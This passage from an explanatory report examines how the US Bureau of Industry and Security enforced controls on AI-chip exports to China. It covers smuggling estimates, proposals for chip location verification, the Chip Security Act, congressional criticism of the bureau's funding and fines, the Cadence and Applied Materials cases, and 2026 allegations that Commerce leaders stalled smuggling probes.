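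The researchers also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers. The listings that gave stock figures implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though they warned that some were probably fake.

The estimate is an extrapolation from known cases and is sensitive to its assumptions. In October 2023 the same two researchers had put the median for 2024 at 12,500 chips if smugglers made a concerted effort, less than a tenth of their later figure. The later range also allows very different conclusions about the controls, since smuggled chips could have made up from 1% to 40% of the computing power China acquired for training AI in 2024, with a median of 10%.

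If the allegations are true, recent prosecutions make the lowest figures less plausible. In the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an FBI official said three men had conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers to buyers in China. The Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), drawing on an NBC report, put the value of the servers at $2.5 billion. At the $50,000 per chip implied by the Malaysian order, that would buy about 50,000 chips.

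However, another FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers". A typical server holds eight chips, so hundreds of them would hold fewer than 8,000. The difference could mean that the servers were much larger than usual, or that the defendants planned to sell far more than they delivered.

In a second, smaller case, agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, on 1 October, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors accuse him of using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to smuggle servers to China. At the same price per chip, $300 million would buy about 6,000 chips, or roughly 4% of the median estimate for 2024.

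BIS took part in the March case and joined the announcement of Lui's arrest, both well after Axelrod had left. The cases show that investigators can find large smuggling schemes, but we can't tell from prosecutions alone what share of the smuggling they catch.

### Whether chips should report their location

Critics of the existing approach argue that BIS should check where the chips are instead of relying on what buyers write on forms. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) describes a way to do this without GPS, which smugglers can fake and often does not work inside data centres. Servers at known locations around the world, called landmarks, send a signal to the chip, which replies using a secret key to prove its identity. The response time shows the chip's maximum possible distance from each landmark.

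Suppose a landmark in Singapore queries a chip and receives an answer 10 milliseconds later. Light travels about 3,000 km in that time, so the chip can be at most 1,500 km away. Mainland China and Hainan are both farther than that, so the chip cannot be in either. A smuggler could delay the answer, but this would only make the chip seem farther away and might draw attention to it.

To make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, a smuggler would have to copy the chip's secret key to a device in Malaysia. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's keys are on the chip and are difficult to extract. A well-funded buyer might still try to extract one.

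Other critics worry about privacy and compare the idea to the Clipper Chip, a US proposal from the 1990s that would have given the government access to encrypted communications. Supporters reply that the checks would reveal only a chip's rough location, not the work it was doing. Location checks would also produce alerts for BIS to investigate when it already had too few agents, but the alerts could direct those agents to chips that had actually gone missing.

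Reporters asked BIS officials about such proposals at a news conference in March 2024. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, was the most sceptical, according to Export Compliance Daily's *No Plans to Mandate Location, Tech Monitoring of Chip Exports*. "There's no technological silver bullet out there," he said, and he wanted proof that the technology worked before BIS considered requiring it. He had spent a lot of time at the Pentagon trying to track sensitive items in shipping containers and had found it harder than people assumed. Thea Kendler, who led licensing, praised companies' own checks on their customers and confirmed that BIS was not requiring location tracking. Axelrod was noncommittal, calling the proposals "interesting".

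Estevez's request for proof was reasonable, but a container is a poor comparison for an AI chip, which is a computer and can respond to a signal. Later evidence suggests that the basic technology is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, said Nvidia's representatives had told him that tracking chips was feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" that March.

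Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025. The original Senate bill required location verification, but the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Location signals would qualify, but so would periodic inspections and, according to Newsroom America, company attestations. The department could therefore rely largely on the kinds of checks that smugglers already know how to evade.

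Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspectors need to arrive at random or with very little notice, or a buyer can prepare for them. The March 2026 indictment gives this objection some support, since prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. A dummy server could not have used the real chip's key to answer a landmark.

Congress became more willing to act in November 2026, after US authorities began to suspect a businesswoman linked to Nvidia's chief executive of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) listed the Chip Security Act among at least four export bills that lawmakers were pushing, and Republicans wanted to add restrictions to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee chair, Tim Scott, endorsed a group of chip measures for that bill, according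 to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott had approved three bills. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. More than three bills were under discussion, so his approval did not guarantee a place for the Chip Security Act. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text.

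## Why enforcement stayed limited: the dispute over money, speed and will

When Axelrod left office in January 2025, smugglers were still getting American chips into China, and Russia was still using them in its weapons. Axelrod blamed a budget that had not grown with the workload. His critics in Congress partly agreed, but they also thought BIS was slow to punish sales to China and trusted large companies too much.

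The most detailed criticism came from the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, under Richard Blumenthal. In *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, published on 18 December 2024, they asked why Russian weapons so often contained chips from the American companies AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. They called enforcement "inadequate at every level". They thought Congress had given BIS too little money and BIS had failed to use the powers it already had.

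### What the Senate staff blamed on BIS

The complaint about fines concerned Axelrod directly because he had said in January 2024 that BIS was on the "cusp" of announcing larger penalties. Eleven months later, it had announced none. The staff overstated the point when they wrote that BIS had not imposed significant fines, since they left out the $300 million Seagate penalty of April 2023. But BIS imposed no comparable penalty in 2024, when it fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 and a Pennsylvania company nearly $6 million.

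Like Axelrod, the staff took the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act as their model. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay American authorities $800 million over bribery. The previous record was $44 million. Many companies then invested in anti-bribery controls. American authorities kept bringing large bribery cases, so companies could not dismiss Siemens as a single unlucky case.

BIS also let companies design their own compliance programmes. It published a guide to what a good programme contains but did not require companies to follow it. As of September 2024, none of the four chipmakers fully followed the guide, and BIS had not reviewed any of their programmes since the invasion of Ukraine. Between October 2021 and May 2024, it reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies.

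BIS officials told the staff that voluntary cooperation was quicker than writing regulations and could suit different kinds of business. The staff accepted that the four chipmakers responded quickly to specific requests, but thought companies of that size should not need prompting. The staff were also troubled that BIS had tried to limit the subcommittee's requests for records because it feared the companies would cooperate less. The staff wanted BIS to make parts of the companies' programmes compulsory and require regular outside reviews, as US law does for money-transfer businesses. Axelrod had relied instead on the fear of fines to make companies build good programmes.

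BIS had not used the full legal meaning of "knowledge" either. Under the EAR, a company acts knowingly if it is aware of a high probability of a violation, so ignoring clear warning signs can lead to a heavier penalty. BIS told the staff it had never brought a case on that basis. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement*, it did so in July 2025, when it fined the California company Alpha and Omega Semiconductor $4.25 million over exports to Huawei. BIS brought that case before Congress provided extra money, so it could probably have used this argument earlier.

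### What the staff blamed on Congress

After inflation, BIS's budget for export controls was about the same as in 2010, but licence applications had risen from about 20,000 in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023. The staff also cited a 58% rise in the value of US exports since 2010, which exaggerates the growth in trade because they did not adjust for inflation.

They thought the shortage was clearest in end-use checks. BIS carried out 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, but only five were in Armenia and none in Georgia. The four chipmakers' exports to those two countries had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022, and by 2023 their exports to Armenia were almost 12 times the 2021 level.

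Where BIS has no officer nearby, it sends two agents, who can usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week. BIS said it could afford to visit such a country only every two or three years. One trip each to Armenia and Georgia would have produced at least 50 checks. BIS fails to clear about a quarter of the companies it visits, so those trips might have exposed a dozen suspicious buyers. The extra cost would have been small for an agency with a $191 million budget, which suggests that BIS also chose its destinations poorly.

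BIS's computer systems dated from 2006. A licensing officer searching for a company as "Inc." could miss the same company entered as "Incorporated", and an agent looking for a phrase in a case file had to open every document. BIS proposed a one-time increase of $100 million for technology and about $75 million more each year, partly to hire staff. The subcommittee's staff thought Congress should fund the proposal.

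In 2024, some House members rejected BIS's request for more money because they wanted the bureau to tighten its controls first, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Senate Committee Releases Report Assessing Commerce's Enforcement of Export Controls*. Axelrod did not write those controls, but his agents went without the money too. A House committee had also complained that BIS lacked China specialists. A former official told the committee's staff that the bureau had only one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

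### Axelrod's reply

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* reports that Axelrod argued at a think-tank event in September 2024 for more money for officers abroad and better software for spotting illegal shipments. BIS had 11 export control officers in nine locations, including new posts in Taiwan and Finland, but none in South America, so agents had to fly to Brazil from the United States.

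Axelrod argued that the Bureau of Industry and Security brought in more money than it cost. That was true of the fines imposed in fiscal year 2023, when the Seagate fine alone exceeded the bureau's whole budget, though Seagate could pay it over five years. Revenue is also a poor measure of deterrence, because an agency that deterred every violation would collect no fines.

The new screening system for licence applications shows how much BIS could gain from better tools. It went live two months after Senate staff inspected BIS's technology in August 2024. In its first two months, Axelrod reported, it screened more than 7,300 applications and flagged over 420, or nearly 6%, for a closer look. At that rate it would flag about 2,300 of the 40,000 applications BIS receives each year, almost three times the 800 or so that BIS had screened by hand. BIS still needs staff, because a licensing officer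 has to examine every application the system flags.

Axelrod answered the charge of slowness by saying that BIS worked urgently on cases involving China, but that such cases took a long time. Gregory Dunlap, who ran the Los Angeles field office until May 2025, gave Export Compliance Daily a similar account. Most field offices had 10 to 12 agents covering several states, and many agents might have 30 cases at once, though BIS did not lead all of them. Agents also usually had to ask the licensing staff in Washington whether an item had needed a licence.

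An agent who divided a working year equally among 30 cases would have about seven days for each, so a complicated case could take years. Axelrod's effort to concentrate on priorities should have freed agents from less important work. If they still had 30 cases each, either BIS had kept too many minor cases or it had far more important ones than it could handle. Dunlap did not say how the number had changed.

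### Cadence and Applied Materials

A month after leaving office, Axelrod predicted that BIS would soon impose large fines on some big companies. "We had hoped some major investigations would resolve in 2024," he told Reuters in *Big fines coming for companies with export violations*, an article carried by Air Freight News. He now expected them to end in 2025. He would not name the companies, but Reuters identified open investigations into Cadence Design Systems and Applied Materials, both of which ended in large fines.

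Cadence sells software and hardware for designing chips. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) summarises the Cadence case, which BIS announced in July 2025. BIS alleged that Cadence had reason to know that one of its customers, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List. Cadence's lawyers noticed the connection and worked to drop the customer, but the company then supplied an associated business.

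Cadence admitted 61 violations and pleaded guilty to a criminal charge. David Peters (2026), who now holds Axelrod's old post, told a House subcommittee that BIS fined the company $95 million. Including the criminal case, the penalties totaled $140 million.

Applied Materials makes chipmaking machines. After the government put one of the company's customers on the Entity List, Applied Materials moved the assembly and testing of some partly American-made equipment to South Korea. Its compliance staff decided that this work made the machines foreign products. They relied on a test that importers use to determine a product's origin, but the test is not in the EAR.

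In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement, the second-largest standalone penalty in its history. This was the legal maximum of twice the transactions' value, so the sales were worth about $126 million. Seagate had paid only about 27% of the value of its shipments, and Bosch had paid half. If half the revenue from an illegal sale is profit, a company that expected a fine of twice the revenue would lose money on average if its chance of being caught were above one in four. A fine of this size is close to the deterrent Axelrod had wanted, but it came a year after he left.

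His forecast, informed by overseeing the investigations, was right about the fines, although only Cadence's arrived in 2025. More importantly, the cases took years. Cadence received a Commerce Department subpoena in 2021 and paid its penalty about four years later, so the investigation lasted through essentially all of Axelrod's term. Reuters had reported the Applied Materials investigation in 2023, more than two years before the settlement.

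These dates support Axelrod's claim that major cases were already under way in 2024. They also support his critics' case, because a company deciding that year whether to risk a sale to China had seen only one very large recent BIS fine. We can't tell how much of the delay came from a shortage of agents, because the Justice Department was also investigating both companies and large companies can afford to contest the government's findings.

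Peters also asked Congress to consider raising the maximum fine. He contrasted the fixed limit, by then about $374,000 per violation, with the maximum of roughly $1.2 million for each illegal arms export. But fines could already reach twice the value of a transaction, which is more than $1.2 million for any sale above $600,000, so raising the fixed limit to that level would matter mainly for small transactions.

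### From enforcing the rules to advising companies

Axelrod joined the law firm Gibson Dunn in early 2025 and became co-chair of its sanctions and export enforcement practice. He now advises companies subject to the rules he once enforced. He helps them investigate their own conduct and decide whether to disclose violations, and defends them against government investigations. His warnings of tougher enforcement could bring the firm business, so they deserve some caution, though he gave similar warnings in office.

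Since then he has mostly questioned whether BIS has the means to carry out its plans. In April 2025 he said the new administration clearly wanted aggressive enforcement but the "bigger question mark" was whether BIS would have the resources. Gibson Dunn's *Partner Matthew Axelrod Says BIS Will Continue to Pursue Companies* (2025) attributes his concern to funding cuts and staff turnover. The next month, in Gibson Dunn's *Partner Matthew Axelrod Interviewed* (2025), he described a tension between the administration's enforcement goals and its desire to contain costs.

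In August 2025 Axelrod objected to a proposal to grant export licences only to companies that shared their revenue with the government. He said in Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Discusses BIS Revenue-Sharing and Export License Challenges* (2025) that this would give BIS "an unavoidable conflict of interest". The public might then suspect that BIS had approved a sale for the money rather than on national security grounds.

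A year earlier he had defended BIS by pointing to the money it brought in, but the two positions are compatible. BIS collects a fine after a violation, and the money goes to the Treasury or a Justice Department fund. A share of revenue, by contrast, would give the government a financial reason to allow a dangerous export. Companies that need licences would also have their own reasons to oppose paying for them.

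### What more money could do

Congress has since given BIS part of what it wanted:

| Fiscal year | Increase sought | Increase granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 123% for Export Enforcement, or about $107 million on the 2025 budget of $87 million | $44 million for enforcing export controls and protecting sensitive technology |
| 2027 | $215 million for BIS, enough to more than double the enforcement team | Not yet approved when Miller & Chevalier published its mid-2026 review |

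If the whole $44 million went to Export Enforcement, its budget would grow by about half. BIS began hiring agents and overseas officers. Axelrod said of the hiring in Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026), "More agents means more investigations, which ultimately means more enforcement actions."

That is plausible, but the record so far can't confirm it. New agents need months of training, according to Dunlap, and a major case can then take years. The large fines of 2025 and early 2026 came from investigations that began long before the new money, so they show that BIS could impose such fines without a larger budget once it had done the investigative work. Money also can't immediately replace experienced staff, and Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS went through significant turnover and a long government shutdown in 2025.

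### Allegations that Commerce leaders stalled cases

News reports in November and December 2026 suggested another explanation for slow enforcement. Current and former officials alleged that Commerce Department leaders had obstructed investigations into Nvidia chip smuggling. The allegations concern the period after Axelrod left, and the department denies wrongdoing.

In 2024, while Axelrod was in office, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. The department's work stopped suddenly in late 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel had emailed the investigators for information about the case, saying that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. This alarmed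 the agents, and some thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia might have tainted the investigation. The case moved to the Justice Department.

The transfer alone is weak evidence of obstruction. Some of the newspaper's sources said it was meant to protect the investigation, and only the Justice Department can prosecute. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said that after staff forwarded the emails to Kessler, he told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". By the same account, Commerce paused its work at the Justice Department's request.

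The Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) defended their work in a joint statement on 16 November. They said BIS agents had visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, after which the Justice Department took the lead. They did not mention the email or explain the transfer.

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) made the broader allegation on 3 December that dozens of investigations into the alleged transfer of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped in 2025, according to the passages in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). Investigators blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others, and began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said. Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely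 false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). Axelrod does not appear to have commented publicly.

The joint statement cited 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The charges show that the government was still pursuing smugglers, but they do not settle the dispute, because some could have come from cases that agents took to the FBI.

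The departments also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration, without explaining how they calculated it. The figure cannot refer simply to total fines, because eighteen times Seagate's $300 million fine alone is $5.4 billion, while the fines on Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch add up to about $383 million.

If the CBS account is right, a shortage of money did not stop these cases. Agents were already working on them, and extra agents would have needed the same leaders' support. Money may still have mattered under Axelrod, since none of the reports alleges that his superiors blocked investigations. Some enforcement continued in 2025, including the Cadence fine.

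Lutnick has yet to answer senators' questions in public. After he backed out of testifying, a Republican senator raised the possibility of a subpoena (Bragg, 2026, *GOP senator floats Lutnick subpoena after he backs out of testimony*). Lutnick now plans to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said the Justice Department is not investigating him, according to EconoTimes' *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls* (2026).
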